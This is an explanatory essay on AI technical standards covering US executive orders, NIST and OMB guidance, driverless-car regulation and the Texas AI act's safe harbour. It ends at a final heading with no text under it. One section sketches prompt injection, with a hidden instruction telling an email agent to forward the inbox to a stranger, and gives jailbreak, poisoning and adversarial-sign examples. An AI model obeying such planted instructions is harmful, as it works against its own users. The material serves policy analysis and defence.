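# Technical standards for AI: easing safe testing and deployment while resisting attack

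## What technical standards are and how they come to bind AI developers

Technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are agreed documents that set out how organisations should build, describe, test or manage AI systems. Most are voluntary, and private bodies write most of them. Governments still rely on them, as they do on standards for wiring or medical devices, because legislatures lack the staff and time to settle technical detail themselves. The United States gave AI standards two tasks on 11 February 2019, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

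Principle 1(b) of the order commits the country to developing appropriate technical standards and reducing barriers to the safe testing and deployment of AI, so that new industries can form and existing ones can adopt the technology. Objective 2(d) directs federal agencies to "ensure that technical standards minimize vulnerability to attacks from malicious actors". These provisions raise the questions of whether a standard makes it easier to try out and sell an AI system safely, and whether a system that meets a standard withstands attack better than one that does not. The order does not specify how these goals relate. Principle 1(b) lists standards and lower barriers together without saying that one leads to the other. The goals can also conflict, because a security test that takes three months is itself a barrier to deployment.

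The order also commissioned two documents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement and standards agency without regulatory powers, produced *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), a plan for federal work on AI standards. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), a memorandum to the heads of all agencies.

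### Four kinds of document

A standard is a consensus document, approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. NIST takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary that the two main international standards bodies maintain. Under it, neither a company's own safety policy nor a statute is a standard.

The definition still covers documents with very different purposes. Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in chest X-rays. A management-process standard would require the company to name someone responsible for risks, keep records and investigate complaints. The best-known example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. A product requirement would apply to the software itself, which might have to find at least 95 per cent of tumours above a certain size. A test method would specify how to measure this,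 including how many X-rays the tester needs, from how many hospitals, and what counts as a miss. The 95 per cent figure is an acceptance criterion, the result a system must reach to pass a test, and a test method need not contain one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to rank AI systems, though even the top-ranked system may be too poor to use.

NIST classifies benchmarks and test methods as "tools" that complement standards, but a tool can become a standard. The agency developed test methods for emergency-response robots so that buyers could compare robots, and by 2019 a committee of ASTM International, a private standards body, was standardising those methods. The Text Retrieval Conference, a programme NIST started in 1992 to evaluate search technology, remained a benchmark. More than 250 groups had taken part by 2019, and the programme did not give them pass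 or fail results.

The differences matter for objective 2(d). A hospital learns from a management certificate that the maker has a procedure for dealing with attacks, but not how many attacks succeed. Only a product requirement, with a test method and an acceptance criterion, sets a minimum level of resistance.

### Who writes them, and how long it takes

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards at the international level. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country, and they created a joint AI subcommittee, SC 42, in October 2017. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC also consist of national bodies and share an AI committee, JTC 21, while ETSI grew out of telecommunications and admits companies directly. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, began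 a series of standards on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016. Unlike these bodies, NIST publishes guidance on its own authority after inviting public comment, and its staff sit on the other bodies' committees. Its guidance is not strictly a consensus standard, but a legislature can refer to it just as easily.

An ISO/IEC standard starts as a proposal. National bodies vote on whether to take it up, and several of them must promise to provide experts. The experts write a working draft, which goes to the whole committee for comment, sometimes more than once, until the committee reaches consensus. Consensus means that no important party maintains its opposition on a matter of substance, so it does not require unanimity. The text then goes to a vote as a draft international standard. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all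 votes are against it. ISO and IEC publish the standard after final corrections, and the committee reviews it at least every five years. CEN and CENELEC follow a similar path, with a public enquiry on the draft and a vote that gives larger countries more weight. The "pr" in a number such as prEN 18282 marks a draft. At IEEE, three-quarters of the ballot group must respond and three-quarters of those who vote must approve.

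International standards take years to develop. When NIST listed the international AI projects in August 2019, the standard on terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, was a working draft, and a report on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, was only a new proposal. The robustness report came out in March 2021 as a technical report, a type of document that provides information but sets no requirements. The terminology standard came out in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Employers donate the time of the experts who draft these documents, which favours large companies.

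### How a voluntary document acquires force

Developers don't have to follow a voluntary standard unless something outside the document attaches a consequence to it. Government purchasing is the clearest example. OMB has reminded agencies that the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires them to use voluntary consensus standards instead of the government's own in both purchasing and regulation, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. A contract that requires a standard makes it binding on the company selling to the government, though companies that don't sell to the government can ignore the requirement.

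The government can impose tough contract terms on AI vendors without involving a standards body. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of federal AI duties by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, lists one such rule for contracts for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The vendor must comply with two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If it breaches them, does not fix the breach within a reasonable time and loses the contract, it pays the cost of decommissioning the model.

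A legislature or regulator can also give a standard the force of law by naming it in a rule. American states do this with the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes. The rule usually names a particular edition, so later revisions of the standard do not change the law.

European Union law leaves developers more choice. The statute sets a general requirement, such as an appropriate level of cybersecurity, and the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard that spells it out. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard and carries a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must presume that anyone who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. A developer may comply in another way, but must then show that it meets the requirements without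 that presumption. The EU's AI Act relies on this system, although its standards came late.

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a person or company from liability if they meet a stated condition, such as following a named framework. Texas has one for AI. Developers there are not penalised for ignoring the framework, but they give up a legal defence they could have had.

Courts can use a standard even when no statute mentions it. In negligence cases, American courts admit industry standards as evidence of whether the defendant took reasonable care, but they do not treat them as conclusive. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held two tugboats unseaworthy because they carried no working radio to receive storm warnings, although hardly any tug owner supplied one. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole trade may lag behind what prudence demands. Meeting the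 industry's standard therefore strengthens an AI developer's defense without guaranteeing that it will succeed, and falling short strengthens the plaintiff's case.

Of these routes, the presumption of conformity and the safe harbour bear most directly on principle 1(b). Each gives developers a list of things to do, where they would otherwise be unsure whether their system is safe enough to comply with the law. That lowers a barrier only if the list exists and working through it is less of a burden than the uncertainty.

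### Who checks

Conformity assessment means checking that a product or organisation meets a standard. The maker can do the check and sign a declaration, which is cheap but lets the party with the most to gain from a pass decide the result. The customer can do it, as when a bank has its own engineers attack a supplier's chatbot before it signs the contract. An independent testing laboratory or certification company can also do it and issue a report or certificate, though the maker usually chooses and pays the certifier. Accreditation exists partly for this reason. Another body, often one with public authority, examines whether the certifier is competent and impartial. NIST runs an accreditation programme for laboratories.

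OMB says the purpose of all this is to increase confidence that products have the required characteristics and that those characteristics are "consistent from product to product". Consistency is easier to establish for light bulbs than for AI. A laboratory that has tested a sample of bulbs from a production line knows a good deal about the next million. An AI system may change with every update and can give different answers to the same input, so a certificate covers one version under the conditions of the test and can go out of date within weeks.

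### NIST's plan and the problem of timing

NIST submitted its plan on 9 August 2019, after a public request for information and a workshop. The plan has nine areas of focus: shared terminology, data and knowledge representation, networking, metrics, methods for testing performance and reporting the results, safety, risk management, human interaction with AI systems, and trustworthiness.

NIST found that eight of the nine areas already had at least some standards, a number of which were originally developed for other technologies. The exception was trustworthiness, which in the plan includes security, accuracy, explainability and several other qualities. The President had asked for standards that minimise vulnerability to attack, but NIST judged that work on AI security standards was still at a formative stage and needed research to give it a technical basis.

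The plan twice quotes objective 2(d) with an ellipsis in place of the clause about attacks. NIST's web page on the plan, *A Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing AI Technical Standards* (2019), prints the clause in full. The omission probably doesn't reflect a policy, but someone who read only the plan would not learn that the order had asked for resistance to attack.

The plan recommends that the private sector lead. Agencies should contribute their requirements and experts, and cite the resulting standards in rules and contracts, but open bodies that work by consensus should write the standards. NIST contrasts this with governments that manage standards centrally and use them as industrial policy, sometimes at the expense of open competition. NIST also prefers requirements that state a level of performance to those that prescribe a design, so that developers can reach the level by different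 means. That preference is harder to apply to security, because a performance requirement needs a way to measure performance, and NIST acknowledges in the plan that the ability to measure the trustworthiness of AI systems was limited.

NIST also argued that standards can come too early or too late. A standard written before the technology is well understood does not suit its purpose and can impede better designs. If a standard comes too late, the leading firms have already built their infrastructure around another solution and have the power to keep it, so nobody adopts the standard and innovation also suffers. NIST's remedy is to review and update standards regularly.

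The argument is sound, but it gives a committee no way to recognise the right moment, and for AI security there may not be one. Researchers may still be unsure how to defend a type of system when companies have already built products around it. A standard would then be overdue as regulation even though the science was not ready for it.

The follow-up was modest. In March 2022 NIST's *A Report to Congress* recorded that the government had appointed a coordinator for AI standards and set up an interagency working group. When the coordinator surveyed the agencies, nearly all thought AI was relevant to their work, but their direct participation in AI standards was minimal. Some wanted to do more but lacked the resources. Congress had meanwhile taken the step with the longest-lasting consequences by directing NIST to write a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI. Texas later based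 its safe harbour on that framework.

### The 2020 memorandum, and whether it still applies

OMB's memorandum of 17 November 2020 covers regulation of AI outside the government. Agencies should consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation is necessary, and must avoid a precautionary approach that holds AI to "an impossibly high standard". They should compare the risk of an AI application with the risk people would face without it, and if the application lowers that risk, the rules should presumably permit it.

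OMB recommends sector-specific guidance, voluntary frameworks, consensus standards and pilot programmes instead of new rules. In a pilot, an agency grants a waiver, exemption or safe harbour for a specific application, collects data on how it performs, and later uses the data to help decide whether to regulate. Many countries call such a supervised trial, with some rules relaxed for a limited time, a regulatory sandbox. OMB also warns that agencies relying on the work of private bodies must make sure that they do not help incumbents entrench themselves or shut out newcomers.

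The memorandum still seems to be formally in force. In September 2025, GAO listed it among the guidance documents that set requirements for agencies, and listed objective 2(d) of the 2019 order as a current duty with no due date. No title on the White House list of budget-office memoranda from January 2025 to June 2026 suggests a replacement. The two main AI memoranda of April 2025 cover the government's own use and purchase of AI, which the 2020 memorandum expressly excludes.

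In practice it has done little. Agencies with regulatory powers had to send OMB a plan by 17 May 2021 and post it publicly. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) reports that a search in late 2022 found no plan from about 88 per cent of the agencies likely to owe one. The search relied on public material, so it may have missed some plans, but any plan that the public could not find would still have failed the publication requirement. The Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021), named after the memorandum's number, essentially states only that the department "has no information in response".

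The memorandum also covers only "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn to perform specialised tasks, and it is doubtful that this includes the general-purpose models that came later. The attitude behind the memorandum has lasted better than the document itself. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them in September 2026.

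### Attacks on AI, and attacks by AI

Objective 2(d) leaves the word "attacks" undefined. Four classes come up again and again, and NIST has since catalogued many variants.

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that the model makes a mistake. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can lead a car's vision system to take it for a speed limit sign. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Poisoning is tampering with training data or model components so that the finished model misbehaves. A spammer could poison a mail filter by getting thousands of junk messages labelled harmless before the filter learned from them. Prompt injection is planting instructions in material that an AI system reads, to make it act against its user. For example, an email assistant might open a message containing an instruction in white text to forward the inbox to a stranger. When the system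 is an agent, meaning that it takes actions such as sending mail or running code, this is usually called hijacking. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer has forbidden, for instance by presenting a request for a weapon recipe as a scene in a novel.

The user carries out a jailbreak but is the victim of a prompt injection, so a test for one may reveal little about the other.

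In all four classes, the AI system is the target. Its ability to attack other computers is a separate property, but people easily confuse the two because both are called AI security. A model may be very good at finding flaws in other people's software and still follow instructions hidden in white text in an email. A mail filter may be very easy to fool even though it attacks nothing. Testers measure resistance by attacking the system and counting how often they succeed, and they measure offensive ability by giving the system practice targets and counting how many it breaks into.

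In 2020, OMB asked agencies to consider both how to stop bad actors from exploiting AI systems and how adversaries might use AI against the companies the agencies regulate. The 2019 objective covers only the first concern. A June 2026 White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, addresses the second. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the order directs agencies to develop benchmarks of AI models' cyber capabilities and asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. A good result on such a benchmark is no evidence that the model is hard to hijack, and anyone who hijacks it can use its skill at breaking into computers.

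## Driverless cars: vehicle safety standards as an obstacle and as a permit

Driverless taxis have carried the public in American cities for years, and their operators must report crashes to the federal government. Outsiders can check safety claims against this record, which few other AI products have. Standards have also directly blocked the deployment of some driverless taxis. Until July 2026, federal rules stopped companies from running a paid taxi service with a passenger car that had no brake pedal, however well it drove.

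### Rules that assume a driver

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, writes and enforces the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Despite the name, these are government regulations, though some adopt industry test methods by reference. A manufacturer generally may not sell or deploy a car that fails any applicable standard.

Under self-certification, no authority approves the car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer checks that the design complies and attaches a label certifying that it does. NHTSA buys and tests some cars. It can order a recall if a car doesn't comply or has a safety defect that no standard covers. In Europe, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale.

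Many of the American standards assume a human driver. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the braking standard requires brakes that work "by means of a foot control". Other standards require mirrors and hand-operated controls. However, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, says in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that the standards refer to steering wheels indirectly but do not require them.

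Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary whose robotaxi has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, tried to use this ambiguity. It self-certified the vehicle in 2022, and NHTSA opened an investigation. In a letter to the agency, Zoox argued that NHTSA had already accepted that a car needs no driver's seat and can do without at least some manual controls, so the agency could settle the matter by interpreting its own rules. NHTSA held that Zoox needed an exemption instead.

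Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company and the market leader, never had this problem, because its cars have kept a steering wheel and pedals that nobody uses. The federal barrier applied to cars without those controls, regardless of how well they drove.

### The exemption, step by step

A manufacturer that wants to sell or commercially deploy a noncompliant vehicle applies under Part 555 of NHTSA's regulations. It can apply on four grounds: economic hardship, the trial of a new safety feature, the development of a low-emission vehicle, or equal overall safety. Zoox chose equal safety, arguing that the standards kept it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. According to NHTSA's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), the applicant must also show that the exemption serves the public interest. The agency then publishes the application, takes comments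 and decides, and may attach any terms it considers appropriate. An equal-safety exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months, for up to two years at a time.

Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) notes that manufacturers have long regarded the exemption process as a roadblock. General Motors applied in 2022 for the Cruise Origin, a shuttle without manual controls, and still had no decision when it abandoned the vehicle in 2024. Since 2015, federal law has let established carmakers test noncompliant vehicles on public roads without an exemption, as long as they don't sell them, but a start-up that had never sold a certified car did not qualify. NHTSA also ran an exemption programme for research and demonstrations, but only for imported vehicles.

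In 2025 the agency opened that programme to American-built vehicles and promised to decide Part 555 applications in months instead of years. Zoox received the first demonstration exemption for an American-built vehicle that August, after what Transport Topics' *NHTSA Exempts Amazon's Steering-Wheel-Free Zoox Robotaxi* calls a lengthy back-and-forth with the regulator. The exemption allowed Zoox to carry passengers, but not as a commercial service.

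Zoox applied for the commercial exemption on 22 August 2025, asking for relief from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, mirrors, wipers and lamps. NHTSA published the application in March 2026, received 120 comments and announced its approval on 30 July, eleven months after Zoox applied. The exemption runs until 31 July 2028 and allows 2,500 vehicles a year, the legal maximum.

The terms are stricter than those for an ordinary car and in effect create a regulatory sandbox with a cap on the number of vehicles. Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public, and it must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, according to Carrier Management (2026). It also operates under permissions that NHTSA (2026) calls Operational Authorizations, which the agency can widen as the technology matures.

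The finding of equal safety does not cover how well the software drives. In its decision, quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), NHTSA says that "there are no performance requirements" for a system that replaces the human driver, and that it cannot demand a higher level of safety when it decides on an exemption. It could check whether the robotaxi stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal, but it had no standard for whether the software notices a child stepping off the kerb. Rob Grant, a former executive at the robotaxi company Cruise, told Axios that the ruling helps Tesla, which has not applied for an exemption for its pedal-less Cybercab and can now be more confident of certifying it alone.

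### Deleting old rules and writing a new one

NHTSA is meanwhile rewriting the standards so that driverless cars will not need exemptions. In March 2026 it proposed dropping the defrosting and wiping requirements for vehicles without manual controls, reasoning that these systems exist to let a driver see out. It expects no harm to safety from this change. *US regulator proposes ending manual brake rules for driverless vehicles* (Vimal, 2026) reported a June proposal to drop the requirement for hand and foot brake controls in such vehicles. *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* (Potter) describes an October draft on lighting that would allow, but not require, carmakers to fit cyan lamps that show when the system is driving.

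These were all proposals. NHTSA had adopted only one change, an interim rule that lets an exemption cover vehicles built before the agency granted it. The rule is part of the package in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Zoox, which already has 105 demonstration vehicles on the road, is an obvious beneficiary.

A test of the driving itself is further off. OMB's regulatory agenda lists a planned rule on assessing automated driving, but the rule has not been formally proposed, and the first request for comment is due in October 2026. According to the agenda, no uniform way to assess these vehicles exists. NHTSA wants to define "behavioral competencies", such as handling a particular traffic situation, and a repeatable test for each. The law requires objective standards, so two laboratories testing the same car should get the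 same result. This is much harder to achieve for a left turn across traffic than for a stopping distance. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE, the automotive engineers' standards body, to gather data. Officials hope to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, some months before the consortium's three years end.

They may miss that date, judging by the record on a simpler function, automatic emergency braking. In 2024 NHTSA set performance requirements for this single task: new cars must brake automatically at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and 45 mph for a pedestrian. In November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline from 2029 to 2031 because the technology had progressed less than it expected (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Advocates for Highway and Auto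 Safety, a campaign group, found the delay confounding when the same department was speeding up driverless cars that rely on automatic braking.

If the design rules end before a driving test is in place, manufacturers will no longer need exemptions, and the cap and special terms attached to those exemptions will no longer apply. NHTSA would keep its recall powers and its general crash-reporting order, but for some years it would have neither a driving test nor a limit on how many untried vehicles a company could put on the road.

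### California's permits

States may not set their own vehicle design standards where a federal one exists, but they control who may drive on their roads. California uses that power to license driverless operation in stages. A company first gets a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test with a trained safety driver, then one to test without a driver, then one to deploy. It must carry $5 million in insurance or an equivalent bond, define the roads and conditions in which the car can operate, and give police a plan for dealing with the car. It also needs permits from the state's utilities commission to charge passengers.

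California's permits resemble a driving licence, but the state gives no driving test. To get a deployment permit, the manufacturer summarises its testing and certifies that it is satisfied the vehicles are safe. The main difference from the federal system is that manufacturers need California's consent first, and the state can withdraw it. In October 2023, after a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian, the state suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its technology, and the service never recovered.

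Carmakers complain that they face different laws in different states. The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced in February 2026, would override those laws, set federal safety standards and allow vehicles without manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) noted that by June the related vehicle safety bill had passed in committee without any major provisions on driverless cars.

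### UL 4600 and the safety case

The SELF DRIVE Act would have manufacturers rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The main standard for safety cases is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020 for autonomous products.

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that the car will not hit pedestrians who cross at night on the streets it serves. The developer breaks this into smaller claims: the sensors detect people in the dark, the software predicts where they will walk, and the brakes respond in time. Each needs evidence, such as track tests, simulations or road data. UL 4600 lists many things the developer must consider or justify leaving out, including unusual road users, failed sensors and gaps in the training data. An independent assessor checks whether the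 argument is complete and the evidence supports it. The developer must also choose indicators to watch after launch and revise the case when they show that an assumption was wrong.

UL 4600 requires a safety case, an argument that the car is acceptably safe, but sets no minimum mileage, required manoeuvres or maximum crash rate. A pass-or-fail test, such as the one for emergency braking, gives every car the same task and threshold, which makes results comparable but encourages makers to design for the test. A safety case can address hazards that no test designer foresaw, but two companies can both conform to UL 4600 with very different ideas of acceptable risk, so much depends on who reads the argument. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that the draft bill did not require companies to routinely submit their safety cases to the regulator, Smart Cities Dive reported.

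### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published by far the largest set of results. In its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than comparable human drivers. The Waymo figure counts crashes in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault. The human figure comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates, weighted towards the places where its cars drive most. The study is observational, since nobody randomly assigned trips to robotaxis and human drivers.

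The human baseline involves judgement. NHTSA estimates that about 32 per cent of injury crashes are missing from police records, and Waymo's published method raises the human crash rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the 82 per cent difference would shrink to roughly 74 per cent. The human rate would have to be more than five times too high to erase the difference, and no known flaw in police data is that large.

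A more serious objection is that the average human driver is a low standard. The average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes, while Waymo runs a modern fleet and chooses where to operate. A 2024 study of insurance claims, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, partly answers this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to about 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than recent-model cars with human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re supplied the data, but Waymo employees helped write the study. Outsiders can recount the crashes in the main comparison from NHTSA's public files, but they depend on Waymo for the mileage.

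Deaths are too rare to establish whether driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its fatality rate was no worse than that of human drivers. Waymo has driven about that far, but its cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in 2025 in which a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light.

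Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the streets they serve. The problems of 2026 were mostly ones that an injury rate does not measure. By July the company had recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway trips because the cars drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, according to Claims Journal. The federal regulator also told the industry that its cars must stop getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had issued two more recalls, one without a fix, as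 Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

These failures are compatible with the 82 per cent. Construction closures make up a tiny share of all miles, so a car can handle them badly and still have an excellent average. But every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so the others are likely to repeat a mistake that one makes at a closure. California's permit system let the state withdraw permission to drive on freeways while leaving the city service, with its half a million rides a week, in place.

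Cathy Chase, who heads Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Axios that "there's no evidence yet that they're safe". That is too strong for Waymo, but reasonable for newcomers such as Zoox and Tesla. Their sensors and software differ from Waymo's, so the miles Waymo has driven provide very little evidence about the safety of either.

### Attacks on cars and on road signs

Crash statistics are a poor measure of how well a car resists attack, because hardly anyone on the road is trying to make it fail. The main rule on deliberate attacks is UN Regulation 155, which the European Union, Japan and others apply but the United States does not. It requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system that covers how they find risks, test their protections and respond to attacks over the vehicle's life. An approval authority or its technical service audits the system and issues a certificate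 valid for up to three years. The manufacturer must then show, for each vehicle type, that it has assessed the risks and dealt with them.

ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard from 2021, describes the engineering work behind this, and manufacturers commonly use it to prepare for approval. Engineers list what an attacker might target, work out how an attack could proceed, rate how harmful and how difficult it would be, and decide what to do about each risk. Neither document sets a maximum attack success rate.

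Both concentrate on hacking, and it is unclear whether they cover deceptive road signs. Regulation 155 has an annex of threats, most of which concern servers, communications, software updates and the vehicle's own code. The nearest entry is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and its example is a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", which could include an altered stop sign if the manufacturer or the authority thinks of it. ISO/SAE 21434 is also broad enough to include the threat but prescribes no test for it. A related standard, ISO 21448, covers sensors and software that misjudge a scene, for instance because a sign is faded, but excludes cybersecurity threats. A car could therefore win approval without anyone testing it on an altered sign.

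Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their image classifier misread the sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. But they had trained the classifier themselves, and it was not part of a commercial vehicle.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks of this kind on the sign-recognition systems of cars on the market. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system. Most did not carry over from one system to another, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

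They traced much of the difference to memory. Many commercial systems, once they have recognised a sign, keep it in memory until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign must therefore prevent the system from recognising it during the whole approach. If an attack hides the sign in 95 per cent of frames, the camera captures 50 frames, and the frames are independent, the chance of hiding it throughout is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent. Consecutive frames are similar, so the true figure would differ, but the effect is large. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the system to detect a sign that isn't there, because a brief false detection can be enough.

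These were driver-assistance systems, with a person at the wheel. Robotaxis usually also have detailed maps, so hiding a permanent stop sign from the camera may achieve little. Temporary signs at roadworks are not on the map in advance, and Waymo's cars went wrong at roadworks in 2026 without any attacker. Testing altered temporary signs first would be sensible, but no American rule requires it. California asks manufacturers to certify that their cars meet industry standards for resisting cyberattacks, but those standards don't mention this kind of attack.

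For ordinary driving, regulators can remove the barriers without much loss of safety. A rule about wipers, for example, protects nobody in a car that has no driver. Waymo reached its low injury rate without a federal driving standard, under regulators who could recall its cars or bar them from public roads. Newer companies have no such record, so the small fleets, mandatory reports and gradual permissions in Zoox's exemption are worth keeping until a driving test exists. Resistance to attack is a separate matter, because a company can drive hundreds of millions of miles without learning how its cars respond to someone trying to make them crash.

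## Texas: legal protection for developers who test and follow the NIST framework

Most AI products have no equivalent of the regulators who can take robotaxi companies' cars off the road. Texas relies instead on the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, a short general statute that took effect on 1 January 2026 and that the state enforces after something goes wrong. The act contains a safe harbour for companies that find their own violations, and one part of it names a NIST document. This protection matters less than it first appears to, mainly because the act forbids so little.

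### What the act forbids

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* bans developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to incite people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. It also bans systems built with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or with the sole intent of infringing constitutional rights or of producing child pornography or illegal sexual deepfakes. Government bodies face extra limits on social scoring and biometric identification, and must tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

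The act's main bans on companies all depend on intent. Under the act, a disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group, does not by itself prove intent to discriminate. A hiring tool that rejects more women because it learned from biased hiring records is therefore lawful under it unless somebody meant the tool to discriminate. The act also doesn't require AI systems to resist attack. A company would not violate the act by selling an email agent that obeys any instruction hidden in a message.

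Only the state attorney general can sue under the act. The act lets the office investigate after a consumer complains through an online form, which the office had to put up by 1 September 2026. It can then demand information including the system's known limitations and the metrics the company uses to evaluate it. The office must give the company 60 days' written notice before suing, and it cannot sue if the company cures the violation in that time. Otherwise, a court can impose penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one, and $2,000 to $40,000 for each day a violation continues.

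### The defence for companies that find their own violations

A defendant escapes liability if it discovers the violation through feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred, or by following guidelines from a state agency. It also escapes liability if it discovers the violation through testing, including red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the system as an adversary would. Discovery through an internal review counts only if the defendant "substantially complies" with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework.

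As worded, the clause does not make compliance with NIST a defence in its own right, though people often describe it that way. A company that follows the framework closely but discovers no violation gets no help from this clause. Nor does a company need the framework if it finds a violation by red-teaming. The sentence is clumsy enough that a judge might read it more generously, but a developer would be unwise to count on that.

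The clause also does not require a developer to fix what it finds. Read literally, it protects a developer that discovers a violation and leaves it in place. A court would probably resist that reading, and might treat the decision not to fix the violation as new evidence of intent.

Two other provisions help developers whether or not they test. A defendant is not liable when another person uses its system in a prohibited way, which covers most jailbreaks. The act also presumes that everyone used reasonable care, without requiring them to follow a standard. In Europe, a developer must follow a harmonised standard to get a presumption of conformity. The Texas presumption is odd because nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care.

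### The NIST framework and the meaning of "substantial compliance"

NIST published its Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups the work of managing risk into four functions. Take a bank that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions:

- **Govern:** the bank decides who is accountable for the chatbot, writes its policies and gives someone the authority to stop a release.
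- **Map:** it sets out what the chatbot is for, who will use it and whom it could harm, such as a customer who gets wrong advice about a debt.
- **Measure:** it chooses metrics and tests the chatbot for those harms, before launch and afterwards.
- **Manage:** it ranks the risks, decides which to reduce, accept or avoid, and prepares for incidents.

The functions break down into 72 outcomes. One of them is that the organisation evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience.

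The generative AI profile followed in July 2024. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confident false statements, help with weapons, and weak information security. It attaches about 200 suggested actions to the framework's outcomes, one of which is to red-team the system against prompt injection and similar attacks. The profile says that not every action suits every organisation. NIST sets no acceptable attack success rate, and the framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

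This makes substantial compliance hard to judge. The act does not define the term, but in other settings Texas courts have generally asked whether someone met the essential requirements of a rule, and excused departures that did not defeat its purpose. The NIST framework has no essential requirements, because every item is voluntary and depends on context. A judge could count how many of the suggested actions the company took, but that would reward quantity over relevance. It would make more sense to look at the risk in dispute. If the case concerns a chatbot that encouraged self-harm, the judge should ask whether the company took the profile's actions on dangerous content or had a good reason not to, and should give little weight to thorough files on copyright. Expert witnesses would disagree about what counts as a good reason, so a company can't know in advance whether it has done enough.

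NIST can also change the terms of this legal defence without a vote in Texas, because the Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile instead of a fixed edition. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House already told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

### A chatbot that fails a red-team test

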